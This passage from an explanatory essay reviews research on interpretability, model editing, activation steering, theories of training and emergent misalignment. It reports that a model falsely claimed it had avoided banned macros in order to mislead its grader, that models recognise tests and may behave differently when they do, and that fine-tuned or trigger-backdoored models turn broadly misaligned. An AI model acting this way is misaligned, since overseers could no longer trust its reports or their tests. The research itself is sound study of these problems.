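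The results for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 were similar. Hugo Bowne-Anderson's summary, *Evaluation Awareness*, reports that suppressing the model's recognition of being tested made it cooperate more with misuse but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Even with that suppression, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 normally did. The results for Claude Opus 4.7 were less reassuring, because suppression increased its deception more than it had in earlier models.

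By June 2026, Anthropic had reported that the internals of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguished tests from real use. The model also mentioned tests significantly more often than its predecessors. Anthropic has so far found only modest effects on behaviour, but a model whose internals distinguish the two this well could in principle behave very differently in each.

Natural-language autoencoders suggested another kind of hidden reasoning in Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros (shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code) in a program. It used one anyway and added a line stating that it hadn't. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the autoencoders' descriptions of its activations referred to that line as a way to mislead whoever would grade the work. The output included the false statement but did not mention a grader.

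Auditors could in principle run tools like these over every conversation, but even a fairly accurate detector produces many false alarms when what it detects is rare. Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens on about 94,000 points in transcripts of Opus 4.6, of which the natural-language tool had marked 198 as showing unspoken awareness of a test. Given one marked and one unmarked point, the lens would rank the marked one higher about 85% of the time. If an auditor set a threshold that caught three-quarters of the marked points and wrongly flagged a quarter of the others, the lens would produce about 150 correct alarms and more than 23,000 false ones. Training a model against any detector can also make the detector unreliable, a risk that Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists as "Goodharting".

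### Comparison with black-box methods

A fair comparison would give two equally skilled teams the same time and money and let only one of them look inside the model. Marks and colleagues' experiment didn't do this, because the team without the weights also lacked the training data. Gurnee and colleagues compared otherwise identical AI agents that used the lens, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder to assess 18 claims about Opus 4.6. The lens did about as well as the far more expensive natural-language autoencoder in four of six cases. But all the agents had some way to read activations, so the experiment can't show how well an agent would have done from the transcripts alone. The correct answers also came largely from earlier findings made with the natural-language autoencoder, which gave it an advantage.

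Where researchers can compare the two methods, reading the text is often competitive with reading the model's internals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their tool on facts such as a user's occupation, and they acknowledge that a language model given the original text would probably score well on all of these tests. Their method also requires training two large networks for each model studied, an expense that a team working only from outputs avoids.

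The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit also relied heavily on black-box evidence. In invented scenarios designed to tempt it, the model mentioned a test in over 80% of its replies, so anyone who read them could see the problem. Steering added an estimate of how much the problem mattered, and using a sentence pair takes almost no effort once a team has access to the activations. The small amount of internal access was probably worthwhile here, though Anthropic did not measure what the same effort would have achieved by other means.

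The main black-box alternative is to make the tests more realistic. Anthropic drew this lesson from the audit, concluding that even a perfect understanding of a model's behaviour in contrived tests would probably not be enough to give confidence about its behaviour in the real world. Auditors can rewrite a scenario to remove signs that it is invented, without access to the model's internals. But if the model stops mentioning tests, they can't tell from its replies whether it believes the scenario is real or still recognises a test without saying so. Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to check rewritten versions of 11 sets of tests. The signs of recognition weakened in all 11, clearly in eight, but did not disappear.

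## Changing a trained model through its internals

Anthropic's auditors steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to expose a fault. Repairing a fault tests more directly whether understanding a network gives researchers control over it. If they know where in a network a behaviour comes from, they should be able to change it there without affecting the rest of the model. They have tried this by rewriting weights and by adding vectors to activations. Both methods can change behaviour a great deal, but knowing where to intervene has helped less than researchers expected.

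### Locating a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where a language model stores a fact such as the location of Seattle's Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In a normal run, the researchers record the activations and the probability of "Seattle".
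2. In a damaged run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle". The model loses track of the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In a repaired run, they keep the noise but restore the recorded activations at one layer and one position in the text. They then see how much of the lost probability returns.

They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single middle layer at the last word fragment of the subject's name brought back 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the layer's feed-forward block, which processes each position separately, and little from attention, which carries information between positions. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward blocks recall facts about a subject once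 the model has processed the subject's name.

This suggested a way to change a fact. Their editing method, ROME, treats one set of weights in a feed-forward block, W, as a lookup table. A list of numbers k that represents the subject goes in, and a list Wk that represents what the model knows about it comes out. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME searches for an output v\* that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes W so that the Space Needle's own input, k\*, produces v\*. If k\* has length 1, a simplified version of the edit changes the output for any input k by

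change in output = (v\* − Wk\*) × (overlap of k with k\*)

The Space Needle's overlap with itself is 1, so its output moves all the way to v\*. A subject with an overlap of 0 is unaffected. A subject with an overlap of 0.3 gets 30% of the change, which might be enough to move another Seattle landmark to Paris too. (The full method adjusts the overlap, using statistics from Wikipedia text, to disturb other facts as little as possible.)

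On a standard set of 10,000 facts, ROME made the model give the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, which trains the model on the new fact, did so 99.6% of the time. The two methods differed more in how far their effects spread. After Meng and colleagues fine-tuned new facts into GPT-J, a larger model, the model got nearly 90% of prompts about similar subjects wrong. ROME was better at making the new fact carry over to reworded prompts without changing facts about similar subjects. Later editors such as MEMIT and AlphaEdit build on the same finding about where models recall facts, according to *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024).

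### Whether the location matters

If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, that should be the best place to edit it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J already knew. For each fact, they measured how much of the lost probability causal tracing restored at a given layer, and how well ROME could replace the fact with a false one at that same layer. Their main measure of success was

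rewrite score = (probability of the false answer after the edit − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

An edit that raises the probability of "Paris" from 2% to 99% scores 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the two measures was −0.13. If anything, facts were slightly harder to rewrite at that layer when tracing found more of their information there. The correlation was close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

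This experiment alone might be an unfair test of causal tracing, because almost every edit worked, with average scores above 96% at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much of it unexplained. Adding the tracing results explained at most another 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most consistently in an artificial task that copied it by adding noise to the subject.

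An edit can succeed in a layer where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. Hase and colleagues suggest this happens because a model builds up information about a subject over many layers, and a strong enough change at one layer can override what the others contribute. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, a successful edit is poor evidence that researchers have found where the model stores the fact, though many studies had used edits to check this.

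The study is strong evidence against using causal tracing to decide which layer to edit for a particular fact, but it doesn't show that tracing is worthless. Tracing also picked out the last fragment of the subject's name, and ROME works better on average when it edits the model's processing of that fragment than when it edits another position. Hase and colleagues tested only simple facts, in models of up to 6 billion weights. More importantly for the wider argument, tracing measures where information is present but reveals little about how the model uses it. Nobody in this experiment knew how GPT-J turns "Space Needle" into "Seattle", and someone who did might choose better edits.

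### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

A similar gap appears when researchers change activations instead of weights. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on two small open models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It tested them on two tasks, using 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, at each of four places in the models. The detection task was to distinguish passages that contain the concept from passages that don't. The steering task was to make the model include the concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction.

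Another language model judged each steered answer on three points: whether it contained the concept, whether it addressed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. It gave 0, 1 or 2 for each, and the overall score was

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

or zero if any of the three was zero. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. An answer that mentions the bridge in every sentence but ignores the question gets nothing.

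For most methods, Wu and colleagues supplied 144 training examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. The prompting method used a language model to write an instruction to include the concept. Three methods were forms of fine-tuning: full fine-tuning, LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, and LoReFT, which trains a small change to the activations. The rest used a single direction in the activations:

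| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
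| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen with the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting and fine-tuning beat every other method at steering. Probes were among the best detectors but almost useless for steering. Using the examples to choose a sparse autoencoder feature greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. So a direction can reliably indicate a concept without having much influence on what the model writes.

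*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) found that most features in a sparse autoencoder either respond to a concept in the input or promote it in the output, and only a few do both. When the researchers chose features by their effect on the output, the autoencoder's steering score on Gemma-2-9B nearly tripled. It then beat the other activation-based methods at one of the two layers tested and came within 10% of the best method at the other.

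The original labels also contributed to the poor results. A language model had written them, and they often described particular words rather than ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead matched features to the tags people put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, steering with features worked about as well as LoRA had in the original comparison, but usually still less well than prompting.

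Prompting has an unfair advantage in one sense, because developers train these models to follow instructions. But the choice of concepts should have favoured sparse autoencoders, since Wu and colleagues took the concepts from a list of autoencoder features. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises those concepts as too fine-grained and poorly organised to show whether a method can control a model's behaviour systematically. A method that can make a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge in a recipe may not be able to make it honest.

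### Later results on the same benchmark

Several teams have since tried to make steering work as well as prompting. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS, which trains an intervention on pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without, so that adding the intervention makes the first more likely and reversing it makes the second more likely. *HyperSteer* (2025) trains a separate network to produce a steering vector from a written description, so it can handle concepts it has never seen. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduced FLAS, which also works from a description but moves the activations in several small steps, recalculating the direction at each one.

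Jin and colleagues collected these steering scores:

| Method | 2B, familiar concepts | 2B, new concepts | 9B, familiar concepts | 9B, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| RePS | 0.606 | not possible | 0.892 | not possible |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

FLAS clearly beat prompting on the smaller model. On the larger one, it led by only 0.022 on new concepts. That lead could easily be chance, since its score on the smaller model was uncertain by about 0.05 either way. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) instead trained its interventions to imitate how a prompt changes the activations. One version of that method also beats prompting on the benchmark's own measures.

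By 2026, prompting no longer always won, but the largest gains did not come from better explanations of the models. FLAS adds a network of 98 million weights to the 2B model and 255 million to the 9B model, and its developers trained it on up to 16,000 concepts. On the smaller model, it overtook prompting somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts. Jin and colleagues studied the paths along which it moves activations only after training, and found them curved and different for each word. Fixed, straight steering vectors may have failed partly because they were too simple, but this explanation came from studying a controller that already worked.

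### Damage from edits and steering

An intervention can reach its target and still harm the model. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and measured many more side effects than earlier benchmarks had. These included losses in mathematics, general knowledge and truthfulness, and changes in social bias and in the model's resistance to jailbreaks. Some of their results for the smaller model, on scales from 0 to 2, were:

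| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost in English | Relevance lost in four other languages | Fluency lost in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR, the imitation of prompting | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 |

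A-PSR inserted concepts more effectively than prompting but lost more than four times as much relevance in English. Relevance means how well the answer addresses the user's instruction. Yang and colleagues also averaged eleven side effects, each scaled to its range. On both models, any method of steering activations that expressed concepts better than prompting also had a worse average. The average gives equal weight to jailbreaks and grammar, which few developers would do, and the methods rank differently from one side effect to another.

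Stronger steering usually does more damage. Very weak steering sometimes improved unrelated abilities, but the improvements disappeared or turned into losses when the researchers reversed its direction. This suggests that the vectors affect other concepts besides the intended one, rather than just adding noise. Subtracting a vector for flattery might therefore also change how the model handles praise, politeness or criticism. Jørgensen and Hansen, who defend sparse autoencoders, describe steering through the autoencoders' features as "controlled damage", more useful for research than for products.

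Edits to weights can also do less than they seem to. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2023) reports that attackers who could make several guesses recovered facts deleted from GPT-J and similar models 38% of the time, even though the facts had been removed with editors such as ROME. The attackers either rephrased the question or read traces of the answer in the model's middle layers. This is a serious weakness if the fact is a step in making a weapon. Edits can also change more than intended. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* found that, in small models trained on artificial facts, editing one fact distorted how the model represented other things and damaged its recall and reasoning.

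Steering has a safety advantage over prompting because a user may be able to talk a model out of a written instruction, but can't remove a vector that the developer adds to its activations. Most of the steering tests assume that the user isn't trying to defeat the intervention. When users tried jailbreaks, RePS kept a forbidden concept out of a model's answers better than a written instruction did. Steering's loss to prompting on AxBench is therefore weaker evidence against using it as a safeguard than against using it to control style. But robustness in one test doesn't guarantee robustness elsewhere, and *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) argues that researchers should judge steering by whether it stays usable under deployment conditions, not by its effect on clean prompts.

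### Shallow understanding or useless understanding

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, hopes to make much more precise changes. Its essay *On Optimism for Interpretability* describes tracing a problem to its cause inside a model and making "surgical edits" that fix it robustly. The essay compares this to shaping a bonsai tree, and present training to giving a wild tree fertiliser. These are the company's aims, and it says that success is not guaranteed. The benchmarks above independently tested the general approach, but not Goodfire's own tools. In those tests, interventions on small open models still tended to disturb too much else to be surgical.

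Defenders of interpretability can reply that these experiments tested shallow knowledge. Causal tracing locates information, a probe finds what correlates with a concept, and an automatic label is a guess at what a feature means. None of them explains how the model works, so we can learn little from their failures about what a real explanation would allow. Potts, a co-author of both AxBench and the RePS study, remains optimistic and wants researchers to favour methods that lead clearly from analysis to improvement.

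The reply is plausible, but researchers could use it to excuse any failure by saying that they needed to understand the model more deeply. To test it, they would have to measure the depth of an explanation before using it. They could explain 50 unwanted behaviours, some more fully than others, and grade each explanation by how well it predicted the effects of untried interventions. One team would then use the explanations to repair the model, while another, with the same data and computing power, could only train and test. Both would have to show that their repairs worked in new wordings and other languages, resisted attempts to bring the behaviour back, and left the model's other abilities intact.

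If better-graded explanations led to better repairs, and repairs to the best-explained behaviours worked better than training alone, the earlier failures would look like a result of shallow understanding. If even the highest-graded explanations gave no advantage, it would be hard to argue that understanding helps with this kind of control. The second team's results are essential because a repair based on an explanation may work just as well without it. Most of ROME's edits, for example, worked just as well at layers that tracing had not picked out.

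Existing experiments cover only parts of this test, and their results are mixed. Sparse autoencoder features steered much better once researchers knew more about what each one did, which supports the defenders. But researchers gained some of that knowledge by trying features and measuring their effect on the output, which is close to trial and error. FLAS shows that training can improve control without an explanation to guide it, though with side effects that a better explanation might help to avoid. OpenAI's circuit for matching quotation marks is closer to a full explanation, but deleting it only broke the behaviour, which is easier than replacing the behaviour with a better one.

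## Predicting what training will produce

Developers would have less to fix if they could predict what a given network, dataset and training procedure would produce. At present they mostly find out by training the model. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory that can make these predictions is starting to appear. They call it learning mechanics because it would describe how training changes a network's weights, much as mechanics describes how forces move objects. Its best results so far concern how efficiently a network learns and how well it performs on average, but predicting what kind of behaviour the network will learn has proved much harder.

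### Five kinds of evidence

Researchers know the exact rule that updates a network's weights and can record every weight at every step, but there may be billions of weights, and they affect one another in complicated ways. Simon and colleagues give five reasons to think that simple patterns exist anyway.

Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. The smallest example has two weights in a row, a and b, so it multiplies its input by u = ab. Suppose the right multiplier is s and the weights start out small and equal. If training uses very small steps, u grows at the rate

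2u(s − u)

Starting from 0.001, u takes about 1.04 units of time to get halfway to a target of 4, and about 3.45 to get halfway to a target of 1. Larger networks of this kind likewise learn the components of a task from strongest to weakest. Ordinary networks also often learn simple patterns before complicated ones.

Networks are also simpler to describe if we assume each layer has infinitely many neurons, just as the gas laws assume infinitely many molecules but still work for a real balloon. This approach showed that the scale of a network's output at the start of training affects whether the network learns new features or mostly keeps the ones it began with.

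Measurements provide a third kind of evidence. Like the heater's corrections, training steps overshoot by more and more if the loss curves too steeply. In the simplest case, the limit is a curvature of 2 divided by the step size, or 100 for a step size of 0.02. When real networks are trained on all their data at once, the steepest curvature of the loss tends to rise to about this limit and stay there. Theorists can explain the leveling off better than the rise.

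Researchers have also begun to understand the settings that developers choose before training. With the simplest training algorithm, for example, doubling both the step size and the number of examples used in each step leaves the course of training nearly unchanged. Finally, different networks often learn similar things. Image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, which suggests that one theory could cover many systems.

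### Whether the theory is possible or worth having

Simon and colleagues hope the theory will help explain learning in brains as well as machines, and will replace much of the trial and error in building AI. They connect it to safety less directly, saying that regulators will struggle to govern a technology nobody can describe clearly, and that interpretability needs firmer foundations. For instance, interpretability researchers often have to assume that a feature is a direction in a network's activations, and a theory of training might show when that is true.

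Some people doubt that such a theory is possible, since competent researchers have looked for one for decades. Simon and colleagues reply that the field is now much larger, has successful networks to experiment on, and has had less time than other sciences took to develop. These are good reasons to keep trying but weak evidence that the effort will succeed. Another objection is that theorists understand only toy networks. Simon and colleagues answer that a theory of one part of training can be useful long before anyone has a theory of a whole language model.

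Others say a theory of data would be more useful. Simon and colleagues agree that both kinds of theory are necessary. This is a large concession, because no one yet has a good mathematical description of the structure in human text. They also consider whether AI might work out the theory first. They expect people to remain involved, and argue that anyone who oversees AI will want a theory people can read, unless they trust AI systems to police themselves.

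The most important objection for safety is that people care about a model's high-level behaviour, which a theory of weights and step sizes can't describe. Simon and colleagues reply that science can study a network at several levels. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. This division of labour is sensible, but it means even a mature learning mechanics might not predict whether a model will be honest.

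### Finding the step size for a large model

The theory's clearest practical success concerns the step size, which engineers call the learning rate. Training is slow if the learning rate is too low and unstable if it is too high. The best value usually changes with a network's width, meaning the number of neurons in each layer. Developers can try many values on a small network, but training a very large one that many times is too expensive.

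Width matters because each neuron adds up contributions from every neuron in the layer before. At the start of training the weights are random, so positive and negative contributions largely cancel. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so their effects add up. Suppose every input to a neuron is 1 and training raises each of its weights by 0.001. With 128 inputs, the neuron's total rises by 0.128. With 8,192 inputs, it rises by 8.192, 64 times as much. Dividing the learning rate by 64 brings the rise back to 0.128.

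The maximal update parametrization, or μP, applies this kind of reasoning to the whole network. For the middle layers, under a widely used training algorithm called Adam, the rule is

learning rate = base rate / width

The first and last layers have their own rules, and so do the sizes of the starting weights. Developers have to follow all these rules, because correcting the learning rate alone still leaves wide networks performing worse than they could. When they follow all the rules, the best base learning rate stays nearly constant as the network widens, so they can find it on a small network and use it on a large one.

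*Tensor Programs V* (2022) tested this on several kinds of network. In an image-classification test, the base learning rate that worked best at a width of 128 also worked best at 8,192. Under the usual scheme, the best learning rate shifted about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192. The researchers also tuned a language model with 40 million weights and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much computation as the full training run.

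This is a good example of understanding that gives control. The theory identified what had to stay constant as networks grew, so developers could choose a setting for a network before training it. However, they controlled only how well training reduced the loss.

The theory behind μP is also incomplete. It describes networks of infinite width and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) notes that researchers have studied the method in language models of up to 10 billion weights, but the first formal proof of transfer across widths covers only simplified, linear networks. Settings that stop a model from memorising its training data don't transfer reliably.

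A formula fitted to measurements can sometimes do better. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, measured the best learning rate for several small models and obtained

best learning rate = 38.46 × N^−0.222 × D^−0.351

where N is the number of weights and D the amount of training text. Doubling the text therefore lowers the best learning rate by about 22%. The formula gave better results than μP on models with 4 billion and 12 billion weights. These were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each word, and Zhou and colleagues had to extend μP to cover them. A different extension might have done better. Still, they predicted the setting more successfully from a measured trend than from the theory.

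### What average loss leaves out

Developers also use fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, to predict the result of training. These relate a model's loss on new text to its size, its training data and the computing power used. For data, a common form is

loss = L₀ + A × D^−γ

With the invented values L₀ = 2, A = 1 and γ = 0.5, and D in billions of words, the loss is 3 after 1 billion words, 2.5 after 4 billion and 2.25 after 16 billion. A developer who has measured a few small runs can extend the curve to predict the loss of a larger run. Nobody can yet reliably calculate the exponent γ in advance from the data and the network's design, so scaling laws are regularities that still lack an agreed explanation.

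Average loss is a poor guide to particular abilities. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about 0.5% of the time. If its accuracy on each step rises to 99%, it succeeds about 61% of the time. Steady improvement on each step can therefore look like the sudden arrival of a new ability. You would have to know which steps the task needs and how accuracy on each will change to foresee it.

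Rare material also barely affects the average loss. If one word in a million belongs to a dangerous subject and the loss on those words rises from 1 to 10, the overall loss rises by only 0.000009. A model's dispositions may not show in the average at all, as with the 100 copies of BERT, which differed greatly despite nearly equal test scores.

### An effect that specialists did not expect

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in general. They had been testing whether models could describe their own dispositions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw without mentioning it. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the fine-tuned model rated the security of its code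 at 15 out of 100 and its alignment at 40. The researchers wondered whether the model was in fact misaligned and began asking it about other things.

The model's answers included recommendations to commit crimes, praise for Nazis and claims that AI should enslave humans. Its answers were clearly misaligned 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. Ordinary GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

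The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that a model trained on secure answers to the same requests showed no misalignment, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the effect. A model trained on the insecure answers also showed none when the researchers had rewritten the requests to ask for flawed code to use in teaching. The same code had different effects depending on what it implied about the assistant that wrote it.

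Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers how surprising they would find various results, and the researchers rated the actual ones highly surprising. Their ratings are better evidence than the team's own surprise because they reflect what other specialists expected. Someone might still have been able to predict the effect, but no existing theory had led the field to expect it.

Later experiments showed that the size of the effect was also hard to predict. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that models gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, found that about 5% of coherent answers were misaligned after training on odd but harmless tastes. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent misalignment in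 only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping training early could prevent it in most cases. These experiments used different models, questions and scoring, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

### OpenAI's explanation and repair

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and measured how much each one strengthened after harmful fine-tuning. They then steered the model with the 1,000 features that looked most promising. One feature with an especially strong effect responded to the speech of morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

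Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on. Strengthening a malicious character makes bad code or bad advice more likely, which lowers the loss on the new examples. But the model also acquires the character's other habits. This would help explain why broad misalignment is easier to learn than the narrow kind.

The team also found a way to repair the model trained on insecure code that needed little data. Training it further on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour didn't fully return to their original level. The repair didn't use the toxic persona feature, so a developer who knew nothing about personas could have tried it.

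The feature was more useful for detection. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, it had already strengthened noticeably, though the model still scored zero on the misalignment tests. The tests detected misalignment only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. An auditor watching the feature would have had an early warning, but only after training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy case, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, they could produce it easily, and the fine-tuning had been brief.

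### Forecasts made before training

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* and claim they can predict the effect from the model before fine-tuning. They recorded that model's activations on the harmful training examples and on 822 test prompts, then measured how far each prompt lay from the average training example. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean a perfect ranking.

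That figure overstates how accurate the predictions would be for a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged the results over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that worked best for each model. Distance shows where a model is likely to misbehave, but not whether a new dataset will make it misbehave at all.

Their experiments on the training data are a stronger challenge to the idea of a single evil persona. When they rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by about half on average. The direction linked to misalignment in a model trained on insecure code was almost unrelated to the one in a model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports finding the relevant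 persona pattern before creating any misaligned model, as we would expect if the persona explanation were right. Researchers can reproduce the effect and often reverse it, but they still disagree about the mechanism.

A harder test is to forecast the result of training on data whose effects the forecaster hasn't seen. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) contains over 5,000 such questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. Each question asks whether fine-tuning would significantly increase a failure such as deception. Leading AI models did little better than chance when asked directly. The best of them would rank a case in which the failure increased above one in which it didn't about 65% of the time.

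The team's own forecaster raised this to 80% on stronger models and different datasets than those it had learned from. An AI agent reads the training data and rates how strongly and how broadly it encourages misbehaviour. A simple formula combines these ratings with how often that misbehaviour has followed other training runs and how prone the model already is to it. The forecaster does not use the model's activations or weights, so it relies more on past patterns than on an account of how training causes the misbehaviour.

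The forecaster would still give many false alarms. Failures increased in about 22% of the test cases. On a sample balanced between increases and non-increases, the forecaster was right about 70% of the time. If it were equally accurate on both, in 1,000 cases with the 22% rate it would correctly predict about 153 increases, miss 67 and give 236 false alarms. The team also measured failures with multiple-choice questions, which may not match what models do in conversation. Removing the examples the forecaster flagged from real training data usually improved the multiple-choice results, but gave little clear benefit when another AI tested the models in open-ended conversations.

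### Averages and rare failures

Simon and colleagues say that learning mechanics favours accurate predictions of average behaviour over strict limits on the worst case, but safety often depends on rare behaviour. Suppose a model handles 100 million conversations a day and does something dangerous in one out of every million, or 100 a day. Even a theory that predicted the model's rate of good behaviour to within 0.1 percentage points couldn't distinguish it from a perfectly safe one. Testing would also be slow, since it would take about 3 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

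Despite this objection, the theory can be useful for safety because many failures are common enough to show up in averages. Examples include GPT-4o's sycophancy and the failures that occurred 20% of the time in Betley's experiment. A theory that had predicted either would have been valuable. Researchers can also average over a narrower group of inputs, as Li and colleagues did when they grouped prompts by their distance from the training data. And if rare failures are extreme versions of ordinary ones, a theory of the average and the spread around it might predict how often they occur, much as engineers estimate how often a flood will top a dam.

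But a network's rare failures may be different in kind from its ordinary behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that two models can misbehave in entirely different ways even when their overall rates of misbehaviour are the same. Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to break down in many "small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases", and accept this to keep the theory simple. They probably have unusual networks and datasets in mind, but people who attack AI systems deliberately look for special cases.

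Betley and colleagues created such a case by training models to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the user's message. On unrelated questions, the models behaved normally without the trigger but were strongly misaligned when it was present. An average over messages containing the trigger would have shown the misalignment, but only someone who already knew the trigger could have calculated it.

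## Choosing training to produce a wanted mechanism

Someone who could predict what behaviour any dataset would produce might also be able to work backwards from the behaviour they want to a dataset that produces it. Working backwards can be much harder than predicting, just as factoring a large number is much harder than multiplying its factors. Timaeus hopes that its mathematical theory of how networks learn will make both possible, and its researchers have tried working backwards on two small problems. Other researchers have gained rougher control over much larger models, sometimes with a single sentence of English.

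### From data to behaviour

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain of causes that Timaeus studies. Patterns in the training data shape the loss landscape, which is how the loss rises and falls as the weights change. The landscape guides training, training builds the network's internal structure, and that structure determines how the network behaves on new inputs. Most current methods for making models behave well, such as training them on good answers or on people's preferences, act only on the data at the start of the chain, so developers have to hope that the right structure forms.

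Timaeus expects, but has not yet shown, that understanding the geometry of the loss landscape will amount to understanding a network's internal structure, how it generalises, and how to control reliably which structures form. If so, we would not need a separate argument to get from explanation to control, at least for the model itself.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also argue that alignment requires this kind of understanding. They cite the history of the steam engine against the view that trial and error will be enough, as Hoogland did in his talk, but that history only partly supports them. They answer people who think networks are too complicated to understand by saying that interpretability research has already found a lot of structure in them. But they concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

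### Accuracy against simplicity

The mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades. It covers models in which many different settings of the weights compute the same function, as happens in neural networks. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ, which measures a solution's effective complexity. To find λ, take all the nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the solution's, and see how much their volume shrinks when you halve ε:

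λ = −log₂ (volume within ε/2 ÷ volume within ε), as ε becomes very small

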